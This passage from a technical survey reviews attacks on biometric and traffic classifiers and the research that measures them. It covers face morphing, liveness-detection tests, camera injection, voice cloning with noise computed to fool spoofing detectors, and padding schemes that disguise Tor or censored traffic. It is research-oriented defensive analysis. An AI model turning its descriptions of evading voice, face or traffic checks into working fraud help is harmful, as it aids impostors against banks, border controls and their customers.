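Ngan and colleagues list contact lenses and photographs of irises among the known physical attacks on iris recognition. But much of the adversarial research alters a digital iris image or the iris code computed from it without testing the result on a sensor, so it is weaker evidence than the eyeglass experiments. A small change to an iris image would have to survive printing, a curved and wet eye, and a camera that records infrared reflection instead of visible colour. An attacker who can edit the iris code has already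 bypassed the camera and the feature extractor, and might find it simpler to replay a stolen code.

Such experiments can show that an iris classifier is sensitive to small changes, but they don't measure how often an attack by a person standing at a gate would succeed.

### Two people on one passport

Face morphing attacks the stored reference instead of the live sample. A morph blends photographs of two or more people into one face, and NIST explains that recognition systems can then match it to each of them. For example, a wanted person's accomplice who looks similar could apply for a passport with a morphed photo. If the official accepts the photo as a reasonable likeness, the government issues a genuine passport that both people can use.

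*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) reports that people without much expertise can make morphs with widely available phone apps and computer programs. Nobody knows how common morphed passports are, because the only known cases are those that traditional border and immigration checks uncovered.

NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures the share of morphs that match both people when the system's false match rate is 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a 2026 talk in which Ngan compared leading developers' systems over seven years. The systems had become much better at recognising genuine users, but their resistance to morphs had improved little or not at all. This is understandable because a matcher has to tolerate differences between an old passport photo and the traveller's current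 face, and a good morph differs from each person by a similar amount.

Defenders therefore use separate classifiers to detect morphs. Some examine a single photo for traces of blending, such as odd textures around the iris or nostrils. Ngan and Grother found that these detectors work on morphs from software they were trained on but are often very poor on morphs from unfamiliar software. Forgers can also remove the traces by retouching the photo or by printing and scanning it. Other detectors compare the suspect photo with a trusted live one, and their accuracy varies less between morphing methods.

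One of the best detectors of this comparison type now catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. If 10 of 10,000 travellers passing through a gate carried morphed passports, the detector would flag about seven of them, along with about 100 honest travellers. At the 0.3% false positive rate used in NIST's public ranking, it would flag about 30 honest travellers but miss more morphs.

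Ngan suggests running such detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, without stopping travellers at the gate. Ngan and Grother say governments could reduce the threat significantly by controlling how passport photos are taken, instead of accepting photos that applicants supply.

### Testing liveness detectors

The main defence against fake fingers and masks is a liveness detector, a classifier that predicts whether a sample comes from a live person at the sensor. Passive detectors analyse an ordinary image or video, while active ones require the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some devices add depth or infrared sensors. Testers measure the share of attacks that a detector misses and its false positive rate.

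Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive face algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. They named only the attacks that several developers could detect well and kept the others secret so that developers couldn't tune their products to them. The table gives the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Missed by the best impersonation detector | Missed by the best detector of people avoiding recognition |
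|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with its edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

Different algorithms were best on different rows, so no single algorithm achieved all these figures. The zeros are also uncertain. The test included only 207 images of silicone masks, and even if the images were independent, a detector that misses 1.4% of such masks in the long run would have about a 5% chance of missing none.

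The zoomed photos suggest that some detectors rely on the edge of the paper or the hands holding it, which an attacker can keep out of the picture. No threshold worked well for the undisclosed type 4. The best impersonation detector had to reject 20% of genuine images to miss only 1% of those attacks. Adding the scores of four good algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack.

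All the images came from an archive, so nobody could adjust an attack after seeing a detector's output. The results show how well detectors recognise known kinds of fake, but not how well they would resist an attacker who targets the liveness detector itself, as malware researchers do with antivirus scanners.

### The Homeland Security tests

DHS tests complete products under conditions closer to ordinary use. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes the department's earlier programme, in which 661 volunteers took selfies on phones. Testers ran passive detectors on stored samples and tested active ones with people present.

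The latest results come from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which covered six active and 12 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three active systems but only one passive system missed few enough attacks to meet the department's minimum standard. Eight passive systems met the standard for false positives, so many products were easy for honest users but not secure enough against fakes.

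| System | Attacks missed | Genuine users wrongly flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |

Another active system missed no attacks but wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. Paravision's result shows that a passive detector can compete with active ones, though the other 11 passive systems fell short.

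Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the rally's standard for missed attacks, though companies' own announcements can give a different impression. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive detector blocked every attack in one class. Since the detector did not meet the standard, it must have missed too many attacks in other classes.

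A remote applicant also has to show an identity document, and the systems that check these documents did worse. The rally tested seven of them on genuine and fraudulent documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one met the target for rejecting fakes, a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, and none was robust. If a system accepts a forged document with the impostor's own photo on it, the impostor doesn't need to fool the face matcher.

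### Injection attacks

A liveness detector can look for paper edges, screen glare or the texture of silicone only if the attacker shows something to a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a file or a computer-generated video. This may be a deepfake, in which AI gives one person another's face. Ngan and colleagues note that software often can't easily distinguish a virtual camera from a physical one on a personal device, and they left injection attacks out of their test.

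Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* quotes the department's concern that common video-call programs let a user replace a real camera with a virtual one without the other participants knowing. This affects DHS because it holds immigration interviews and checks identities online.

Injection also makes purely digital experiments more relevant. Sharif and colleagues dismissed their faint whole-face changes as impractical because no printer could reproduce them, but an attacker who can bypass the camera and insert an image file doesn't need to print anything. Such an attacker could also submit altered iris images, or use hill-climbing if the system reveals its scores.

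The defence must therefore check that the image came from a real camera, as well as what it shows. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts* described both the detection of injection attacks and the standard tests for it as still maturing. In September, researchers at the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo published a common vocabulary for selfie fraud (Singal, 2026, *Beyond 'deepfake'*), and DHS extended its testing to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

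## Voice and behavioural recognition

A bank that identifies customers by their voices over the telephone does not control the microphone, so an attacker can inject false speech into the call without tampering with any equipment.

### How a machine recognises a speaker

A speaker verification system uses a neural network to turn a recording into a vector, a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on how long the person spoke. Developers train the network so that recordings of one person give vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores a vector when the user enrols and compares later recordings with it, usually by cosine similarity:

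similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96.

A good match doesn't show that a person was speaking. Many systems therefore add a spoofing detector, a second classifier that looks for traces left by speech software or a loudspeaker. The sample must then reach two thresholds, t for the match and u for the detector:

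accept if similarity ≥ t and the detector's score for genuine speech ≥ u

Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes. A detector that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%.

People often confuse three attacks on voice recognition systems. In a replay attack, the attacker plays a recording of the victim, which can only contain words the victim has said. Asking for a new phrase each time makes most old recordings useless. In voice cloning, software produces new sentences in the victim's voice from text or from the attacker's own speech. In an attack with computed noise, the attacker adds a faint sound that makes the model misjudge a recording, which need not sound like the victim. Attackers can combine these methods.

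### Cloned voices

Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, cloned the voices of 90 speakers with two publicly available programs, using less than five minutes of speech from each speaker. They first submitted the clones as audio files. For native English speakers, the better program fooled Resemblyzer, an open-source verifier, 50.5% of the time with one speech collection and 100% with another. It fooled Microsoft's Azure service 29.5% and 21.5% of the time with the same two collections. The 100% rate may overstate the danger because part of the cloning program was trained in the same way as Resemblyzer.

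They then tested the attack over the air. Fourteen volunteers played clones of their own voices from a loudspeaker six inches from a phone. Nine of them got into their accounts on WeChat, a messaging and payment app, but on average only 1.33 of each volunteer's six clones worked, or about 22%. WeChat allowed six voice attempts a day, enough to try them all. Amazon's assistant Alexa accepted 62% of the cloned commands, but this is weaker evidence because Alexa sometimes also accepted a different person's ordinary voice.

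The similar rates for Azure and WeChat suggest that a short distance through air does little to stop a cloned voice, although the two systems differ in other ways. The quality of the source recordings mattered much more. When Wenger and colleagues added noise to the victim's speech before cloning it, the success rate fell to zero on both Resemblyzer and Azure.

More recent cloning programs do better. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each speaker. They set their verifier to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors, but it accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the three programs' clones. The abstract refers to commercial verifiers, but the verifier the paper describes is a standard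 design that Hong and colleagues trained themselves and tested only with audio files.

The clones' average similarity to their victims ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold high enough to stop most of the clones would therefore also reject many genuine customers.

### Replaying speech through air

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) studied replay combined with cloning. They played and re-recorded real and synthetic speech in six languages, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. They tested only spoofing detectors, so the results don't show whether a verifier would still have matched the voices.

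Re-recording raised the best detector's equal error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%. The table shows how often this detector classified speech correctly. Four of the rows each represent a speech generator.

| Source of the speech | Original file | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after training with room echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
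| XTTS v2 | 100% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Real people | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

In the last row, a re-recorded human voice counts as genuine, which is correct if the aim is to detect computer-generated speech. For a bank, however, the same result would mean that a detector trained only to recognise synthetic speech had missed 97.7% of ordinary replay attacks, which use a recording of the real customer.

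Adding ordinary noise to the files changed the detector's accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Müller and colleagues conclude that playback removes the traces of synthesis that the detector relies on. Training with the echoes of the test rooms lowered the equal error rate on re-recorded speech to 11%. A defender wouldn't normally know the attacker's room, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) also found that replay detectors performed poorly when real rooms differed from simulated ones.

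*ReplayFactor* (November 2026) found that replayed human and synthetic speech still overlapped in the features of a detector designed to handle replay. It also found that loudspeakers differ in how much they weaken sound above 4 kHz, so a detector trained on one device may not suit another.

### Computed noise

Cloning software isn't designed to get past a spoofing detector. Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, asked whether computed noise could help cloned speech pass a verifier and a detector together. They trained surrogates for both and calculated a small change to the sound wave, roughly by solving:

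minimise [the surrogate detector's evidence of synthesis] + [the distance from the victim's voice], within a limit on the size of the change

The second term is needed because noise that fools the detector can also make the speech resemble the victim less. The researchers then submitted the altered speech to target models they had not used in the calculation.

Without the noise, the voice clones passed the verifier 71.65% of the time when it was used alone, but at most 3.64% of the time when it was combined with the detector. With the noise, the best success rates against three combined systems were 34.1%, 73.5% and 93.6%. In a matching test of whether listeners could tell the altered clones from the unaltered ones, 20 participants answered correctly 54% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

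These attacks supplied the sound as files, which requires an attacker to bypass the phone's microphone. Kassis and Hengartner also simulated a telephone call by compressing the speech, sending it over the internet and dropping 2% of the data packets. The highest success rate was 37.2%, compared with 5.8% without the noise. This test used different target models, so the gap between 93.6% and 37.2% doesn't measure the effect of the line alone. But compression does remove some of the computed noise, and over the simulated line the attack worked best with the largest changes they tried.

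A further obstacle is that playing computed noise through air can weaken or alter it until it no longer works, as Müller and colleagues note. Printing would have destroyed the faint changes in Sharif and colleagues' face images in much the same way. Playback does, however, help cloned speech get past a detector.

### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public contests, held since 2015, in which teams build spoofing detectors and test them on the same data. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers built the latest edition. Earlier contests used studio recordings of about 100 speakers, while this one used nearly 2,000 volunteers who recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. The contributors who supplied the fake speech could test it on stand-in speaker verifiers and spoofing detectors, and adjust their software to fool both.

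The training data contained eight kinds of attack, and the final test contained 16 others. Seven of these used filters designed to fool a model. The Malafide filter targets the spoofing detector, and the Malacopula filter targets the speaker verifier. Teams could enter a detector alone or a complete system that also verified the speaker. They could train only on the contest's data (the closed condition) or use models already trained on large speech collections (the open condition).

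Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, report the results of 53 teams. The better of the two detectors that the organisers supplied for comparison had an equal error rate of 29.1%. The best entry reached 8.6% in the closed condition and 2.6% in the open one. Teams were ranked by a cost that weighs the two kinds of error:

cost = 1.9 × share of genuine speech rejected + share of fakes accepted

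In the closed condition, adding Malafide to one cloning method substantially increased the typical cost for detectors. Malacopula affected detectors less but raised the typical cost of complete systems by more than 0.1. Large pretrained models narrowed the gap between filtered and ordinary fakes, but filtered fakes generally remained harder to detect. *Malacopula* (2024) reports that the filter works on several verifiers but lowers speech quality, and that a standard spoofing detector caught it under controlled conditions.

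MaryTTS, an older program that joins pieces of recorded speech, was the hardest attack in the closed condition but among the easiest in the open condition, where the hardest was YourTTS, a neural cloning program. YourTTS remains difficult. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a newer detector with an equal error rate of 7.7% on YourTTS, compared with 3.6% on the contest's data overall and 0.5% on the easiest attack.

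The contest ranked each entry at its own best threshold, which nobody can know in advance. The organisers also evaluated the entries at a threshold of about −0.64, fixed beforehand. The winner of the open condition gave every recording a score between 0 and 1, so at this threshold it would have accepted every fake. A simple conversion of the scores fixes most of the problem.

### Detectors facing unfamiliar voice generators

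Wang and colleagues also tested four of the top five open-condition entries on data from earlier contests and on internet recordings of celebrities and politicians. The detectors' equal error rates rose from between 3.3% and 4.3% on samples from ASVspoof 5 to between 10% and 27% on the other data, except for one rate of 6.9%. Some of these recordings were years older than ASVspoof 5, so the detectors were failing on unfamiliar data and not only on better fakes.

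Hong and colleagues found a similar failure with newer generators. Their detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on the three cloning programs it was trained on, but 24.84% on eight speech generators outside its training data. At the threshold that produces the second rate, a bank would reject about a quarter of its real customers and accept about a quarter of the clones. The second test used only 169 synthetic clips and 157 real ones. Most of the synthetic clips came from closed systems or public demonstrations, which may show a generator at its best.

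Changing the language did less harm. The same detector, trained on Mandarin, had equal error rates of 3.5% and 4.6% on two English collections. Background noise raised the rate to 16.2%, but training with noisy examples brought it down to 2.6%. Defenders can prepare for noise because they know its general character, but they don't know what traces the next generator will leave.

*VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight off-the-shelf detectors on recent speech generators and ordinary audio processing in two languages. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, and many did no better than guessing. The detectors were not retrained, so the results apply to operators who install one and leave it unchanged. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes an earlier test on fakes that circulated in 2024. Audio detectors scored about half as high on a standard accuracy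 measure in that test as they had on older test collections.

### Typing, touch, gait and body signals

Behavioural systems recognise people by how they do something. The success rates for cloned voices are a poor guide to how often attacks on these systems would succeed, because attackers can find recordings of many people's voices online but usually not of their typing rhythm or heartbeat.

A typing classifier measures how long each key stays down and how much time passes between keys. A simple one compares these timings with the user's own habits:

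distance = the average over all timings of |new timing − user's mean| ÷ user's usual variation

If a user typically holds a key for 90 milliseconds, give or take 10, a hold of 120 milliseconds counts as an error of 3, because it is off by three times the usual variation. The same hold counts as an error of only 1 if the user's timing usually varies by 30 milliseconds, so an impostor has to be most accurate where the user is most consistent.

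An impostor could practise the victim's typing rhythm, which requires a recording of it and some feedback. Software can produce key presses at almost any chosen moment, so the difficulty is finding the right timings. Without a recording, a program could generate timings common among many people, much like fingerprints that match many users. With a surrogate model, an attacker could use gradients to calculate timings that reduce the distance to the victim's profile.

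Touch classifiers measure the speed, direction and curve of a swipe, and sometimes its pressure and the area of contact. An observer can see the path of a swipe but not its pressure, so they can only partly imitate it by watching. Gait classifiers use the motion sensors in a phone or watch, or the moving outline of a body on video. Height, weight and build limit how well a person can imitate someone else's gait, but they don't limit an attacker who can feed false sensor readings into the software.

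Heart-based systems measure the electrical waveform of each heartbeat, and brain-based systems measure voltages on the scalp, often while the user looks at or listens to something. People can't change these signals at will to match another person's, so imitation is of little use. An attacker would need a recording of the victim's signal, or a close enough synthetic one, and a way to deliver it to the electrodes or the software that processes their output.

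## Identifying encrypted network traffic

Encryption hides the contents of network traffic, but anyone along the route can still see how much data passes in each direction and when. A classifier can often use these patterns to identify the website or app a person is using. The usual roles are reversed here, because the classifier may belong to a censor or an eavesdropper and the evader may be an ordinary user who wants privacy.

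Website fingerprinting uses a person's encrypted traffic to identify which website they are visiting. Papers on it call the classifier the "attack" and the altered traffic the "defence", the reverse of the usual terms in malware research. Below, "classifier" means the observer's program, "evader" means the user or a privacy tool acting for them, and "defence" means a method of altering traffic.

### What encryption leaves visible

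*A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares what different kinds of encryption hide. HTTPS, the standard protection for websites, encrypts a page but not the address of the server it comes from. A virtual private network (VPN) sends all of a user's traffic through one provider's server, so an observer near the user sees only a connection to that provider. Tor, an anonymity network run by volunteers, sends traffic through three relays, none of which receives both the user's address and the destination's.

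In each case, the observer can still record the time t, direction d and size s of every packet. This record is called a trace:

trace = (t₁, d₁, s₁), (t₂, d₂, s₂), (t₃, d₃, s₃), …

A trace records each packet's direction as +1 if it leaves the user and −1 if it arrives. A classifier can use the trace to compute the number of packets, the time between them and the length of each burst, which is a run of packets in the same direction. For example, a page full of photographs produces small outgoing requests followed by long incoming bursts, while a chat app exchanges a few small packets at irregular intervals. To train the classifier, the observer visits each site many times, records the traces and labels them.

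Tor removes packet size as a clue by sending all data in cells of 512 bytes. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) reports that the first fingerprinting classifier tested on Tor relied on packet sizes and identified only 3% of visits among 775 sites. In 2011, a classifier with better features reached 55% on the same data, and later ones reached about 90% on other datasets.

### What an evader can change

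| Change | What it hides | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pad packets | Their true size | More data, up to the network's maximum packet size |
| Delay packets | Their true timing | Slower loading |
| Add dummy packets | The number of packets and the length of bursts | More data, and the other end must discard them |
| Split traffic across routes | Part of the trace | An observer of every route still sees all of it |

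Evaders can use these changes to make small, fast traffic look large and slow, but not the reverse, because a packet can't be smaller than its content or leave before its data exist. Evaders also send only one direction of the traffic, so they need a cooperating relay on the far side of the observer to alter the packets coming back from a website.

Researchers measure the cost of a defence in two ways:

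bandwidth overhead = extra data sent ÷ data sent without the defence

delay overhead = extra loading time ÷ loading time without the defence

A defence with a bandwidth overhead of 50% and a time overhead of 25% would increase a 2-megabyte page to 3 megabytes and its loading time from 4 seconds to 5.

### Deep Fingerprinting

Sirinam and Juarez built their classifier from a convolutional network, a design already successful at recognising objects in photographs. It received only the sequence of directions, a list of +1s and −1s, and learned for itself which patterns mattered. On 95 websites with 1,000 recorded visits each, it identified the correct site for 98.3% of visits. This was a closed-world test, which assumes the user never visits any other site.

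They then retrained the classifier on traffic altered by four defences. Retraining is a fair test because an eavesdropper can run a published defence and record as many altered visits as they like. In malware detection, the evader usually acts last, since the detector is already in place when the altered program arrives. An eavesdropper on encrypted traffic can instead adapt the classifier after the defence is applied, and can even store traffic and classify it years later with a better program.

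The table shows the results. Its last column gives the highest accuracy that Khajavi and Wang (2025), in *Lightening the Load*, found in later publications. Those figures come from different experiments, so only large differences from the 2018 results are meaningful.

| Defence | Bandwidth overhead | Delay overhead | Deep Fingerprinting, 2018 | Highest accuracy by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 0% | 90.7% | 96.6% |
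| Walkie-Talkie | 31% | 34% | 49.7% | 93.9% |
| BuFLO | 246% | 137% | 12.6% | not listed |
| Tamaraw | 328% | 242% | 11.8% | 25.3% |

WTF-PAD fills unusually long gaps in traffic with dummy packets. In its developers' tests, it lowered an older classifier's accuracy from 92% to 17%, and Tor's developers were considering a defence of this kind. Sirinam and Juarez attribute its failure against convolutional networks to the networks' ability to recognise a pattern wherever it occurs, since WTF-PAD disturbs some parts of a trace but leaves others nearly intact.

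Walkie-Talkie makes the browser and the website take turns sending data, and pads the traffic of paired sites so that both produce the same trace. A classifier cannot distinguish the two sites, which limits its accuracy to about 50%. However, the correct site was among its top two predictions 98.4% of the time, so an eavesdropper who knew which language the user reads could often rule out the decoy. The limit also depends on keeping the pairs fixed, and accuracy rose to 87.2% when the browser chose a decoy at random for each visit.

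BuFLO and Tamaraw, which send packets at a constant rate, made traffic hard to identify but more than tripled the amount of data sent. Sirinam and Juarez considered their overhead too high for Tor.

### Mockingbird and the problem of the future

The defences above follow general rules about padding. In *Mockingbird*, Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019) instead turned traces into adversarial examples. They first tried a standard gradient method, but a classifier trained on its output could still recognise the sites, because changes that followed the gradient were predictable enough to learn.

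Mockingbird makes the search less predictable. It picks a random trace from another site as a target and gradually adds packets to the user's bursts to make them more like the target's, switching to new random targets along the way. It uses a surrogate classifier only to check whether the altered trace still looks like the original site. As a result, two visits to the same site usually look like visits to different sites.

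After retraining on traces protected by Mockingbird, Deep Fingerprinting identified the site in 42% or 58% of visits, depending on the setting, compared with about 98% without the defence. The best result by any classifier was 62%. Mockingbird's bandwidth overhead was 58%, against 64% for WTF-PAD in the same tests. The correct site was among a classifier's top two guesses at most 72% of the time, compared with 97% for Walkie-Talkie, so Mockingbird leaves the eavesdropper with more candidates than Walkie-Talkie does.

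Mockingbird needs the complete sequence of bursts before it can alter the first one. A browser cannot wait for the complete trace, because most of it consists of the website's replies, which arrive only after the browser sends its requests.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that Tor could get round this by keeping a database of recent traces and distributing it to users, whose computers would plan the alteration from an old recording before each visit. This assumes that the next visit will resemble the recorded one, but Khajavi and Wang found that a single page produces several distinct patterns, which they attribute to factors such as changing advertisements, personalised content and versions for different countries. Planning also took about half a second for most sites on a powerful graphics processor, and up to three seconds for some.

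### Blind perturbations

Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, avoided the problem by computing one alteration that works on any traffic. Let x be a trace, δ the alteration and f the classifier. They looked for a single δ such that:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), for as many different traces x as possible

For example, δ might specify a dummy packet at certain positions in the trace and a short delay at others. The evader computes δ in advance from sample traffic and applies it to live traffic packet by packet, without knowing what comes next. Adding δ could produce an impossible trace, such as one with packets in the wrong order, so at each step of the search the program converts the result into the nearest trace that a network could carry.

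Nasr and colleagues report that this method cut the accuracy of leading fingerprinting classifiers by 90% with 10% bandwidth overhead. They also tested it against flow correlation, in which an observer at both ends of the Tor network tries to match traffic entering it with traffic leaving it. Small random-looking delays, varying by about 50 milliseconds, lowered the share of correctly matched connections from 90% to 20%.

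The fixed pattern is also the method's weakness, because a classifier can learn a pattern that doesn't depend on the traffic. Nasr and colleagues found that adversarial training designed for their method worked better as a countermeasure than defences borrowed from image recognition. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) later tested blind perturbations on application classifiers, trying to make traffic pass as one chosen application. The success rate fell from 18.4% to 8.2% after the classifier was retrained once, and to 5.5% after it was retrained twice. They allowed only padding and delay, without dummy packets, and only in the first 30 packets of a connection, so the original method might have done better.

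### Constant rates and provable limits

Tamaraw sends packets at fixed intervals instead of trying to mislead a particular classifier. The interval can differ by direction, for example 0.04 seconds for outgoing packets and 0.012 seconds for incoming ones. It sends a dummy packet when no data is ready, and queues any data that doesn't fit in the next packet. After the page has loaded, it keeps sending until the number of packets in each direction is a multiple of a chosen number L. With L = 100, a page that needs 1,240 incoming packets gets 1,300.

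Tamaraw works live because none of these steps requires knowledge of the coming traffic. It also allows a proof. All altered traces have the same rhythm, so they differ only in length, and a classifier can do no better than name the most common site among traces of the same length:

highest possible accuracy = the sum, over all lengths, of the number of traces from the most common site at that length ÷ the total number of traces

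Suppose 100 visits produce traces of only two lengths. Sixty have the first length, and the most common site accounts for 12 of them. Forty have the second, and the most common site accounts for 10. No classifier can identify more than 22 of the 100 visits on average, even with retraining. This limit depends on how often people visit each site, and it would be higher if one site dominated.

Khajavi and Wang tried to reduce Tamaraw's overhead with a version called Adaptive Tamaraw, which starts every visit at the standard rates. As the page loads, a classifier on the evader's side matches it to a group of similar traffic patterns from several sites, and the defence switches to rates chosen to lower the overhead for that group. An eavesdropper can usually tell from the switch which group the page belongs to, and the proof assumes that they can, so the defence relies on the other sites in the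 group to hide which one was visited.

A larger minimum group size, k, gives more protection but smaller savings. The table gives averages over 33 choices of the standard rates.

| Setting | Tamaraw: bandwidth and delay overhead | Adaptive version: bandwidth and delay overhead | Limit on accuracy, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, L = 100 | 158% and 83% | 136% and 68% | about 75% |
| k = 7, L = 100 | 158% and 83% | 144% and 74% | about 45% |
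| k = 30, L = 1,000 | 258% and 199% | 248% and 150% | under 17% |

The limit below 30% and the combined saving of 99 percentage points reported in the abstract come from different settings. The 99-point saving requires the smallest groups, k = 2.

Khajavi and Wang also retrained four strong classifiers on the altered traffic, using k = 7 and four choices of rates. The best classifier reached 33% to 40% accuracy, always two to five points below the proven limit, so the limit is a realistic estimate of what an eavesdropper could achieve.

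The adaptive version of Tamaraw saves almost no bandwidth on websites outside its training data. With delay overhead capped at 10%, ordinary Tamaraw needs a bandwidth overhead of 279%, while the adaptive version needs 227% for sites in its training data and 277% for new ones. People visit far more sites than any training set contains, so the 227% figure applies to only part of their browsing.

### Splitting traffic across routes

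TrafficSliver, another defence, sends parts of the same visit through different routes in the Tor network, so that an observer on one route sees only some of the packets. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how it splits them. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCSM*, trained a classifier on unlabelled traffic and then adapted it with ten labelled visits per site. The classifier's F1 was 90.8 on unaltered traffic. It fell to 81.2 when TrafficSliver sent packets along the routes in turn, to 59.6 when it separated outgoing from incoming packets, and to 17.0 when it sent batches of packets along randomly chosen routes, with some routes chosen more often than others.

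These results apply to an observer who sees only one route, such as the operator of a single relay. The user's internet provider may carry all the routes and could reassemble the traffic.

### Disguising an application from a censor

A censor has less time than an eavesdropper because it must classify a connection from the first few packets to block it before it becomes useful. Keeping more packets from millions of connections would also take a lot of storage. The evader's aim is harder to achieve against a censor, because a censored application must be mistaken for one that the censor allows. Against an eavesdropper, any wrong guess about which site the user is visiting protects the user.

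Wu and colleagues built NetGuise to test this situation. The user's computer and a relay beyond the censor may pad and delay packets, but they can't add, remove, split or reorder any. Overhead is limited to 30% for bandwidth and 50% for delay. A neural network learns from surrogate classifiers how to change one application's traffic into another's, and never queries the censor's classifier. The four classifiers tested used the first 30 packets of each connection, and each had an average F1 above 92 on unaltered traffic.

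NetGuise ran in two modes. In the first, it had access to all 30 packets before altering any, which, as with Mockingbird, is impossible on a live connection. In the second, it had access only to the packets sent so far and couldn't revise earlier changes. The table shows how often traffic was classified as the chosen application.

| Data | With all 30 packets known | Live |
|---|---|---|
| VPN traffic, 5 types | 82.0% | 33.2% |
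| Mobile apps, 12 types | 81.8% | 5.6% |

The live rate for mobile apps is barely better than the 3.2% that random padding and delay achieved. Live traffic avoided its own label more often, 56.3% of the time on the VPN data and 41.9% on the mobile data. This would be enough against an eavesdropper who wants to know which app somebody is using, but not against a censor who blocks everything unfamiliar. Comparing live results with those that assume knowledge of the whole trace is useful well beyond this one program, because many earlier studies reported only the latter.

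Success also depended on which application the traffic had to imitate. With all packets known, tunnel and proxy traffic passed as video streaming 85.8% of the time. Streaming packets were on average 467 bytes larger, so padding could make up most of the difference. Internet calls passed as chat 78.5% of the time, mainly through added delay.

Wu and colleagues sent 200 of the altered connections through a small test network, and 80.1% still passed as the chosen application. When the original traffic would have just filled the link, the padding pushed it over capacity, and the link dropped 1.84% of packets.

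### How the censor can respond

Wu and colleagues then let the censor retrain on correctly labeled altered traffic, while NetGuise also retrained before each round. NetGuise's success rate on the VPN data fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after the first round and to 43.5% after the fourth, with each round helping the censor less than the one before.

Changing what the classifier looks at was more effective:

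| What the classifier uses | F1 on unaltered traffic | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 97.2 | 82.4% |
| First 50 packets | 98.8 | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets | 97.7 | 26.1% |
| First 30, directions and timing only | 62.1 | 42.3% |
| First 30, directions only | 41.5 | 2.7% |

Waiting for 100 packets didn't make the classifier less accurate, though the censor has to store more and block later. Using only packet directions, which NetGuise can't change, nearly eliminated evasion but made the classifier too inaccurate to be of much use. NetGuise altered only the first 30 packets in all these tests. An evader who altered more packets would probably do better against a classifier that waits for more of them, but with more overhead.

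All the results in this table come from the mode in which NetGuise had all 30 packets in advance. Nobody has yet shown how far the live success rate of 33.2% would fall against a retrained classifier. NetGuise also does not change the opening messages of an encrypted connection, which reveal the software making it, so a censor could notice software for one application producing traffic that looks like another's. Wu and colleagues left out censors who block known relay addresses or connect to a suspected relay to see how it responds.

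They cite measurements showing that national censorship systems detect and block some encrypted traffic in real time. However, the classifiers they tested were research models, not copies of any government's system.

### What laboratory accuracy means in practice

An accuracy of 98% in a closed-world test says little about how often an eavesdropper's alarms would be right, because most people rarely visit the sites that the eavesdropper is monitoring. The share of alarms that are right is called precision:

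precision = (detection rate × share of visits that are monitored) ÷ [(detection rate × share monitored) + (false positive rate × share not monitored)]

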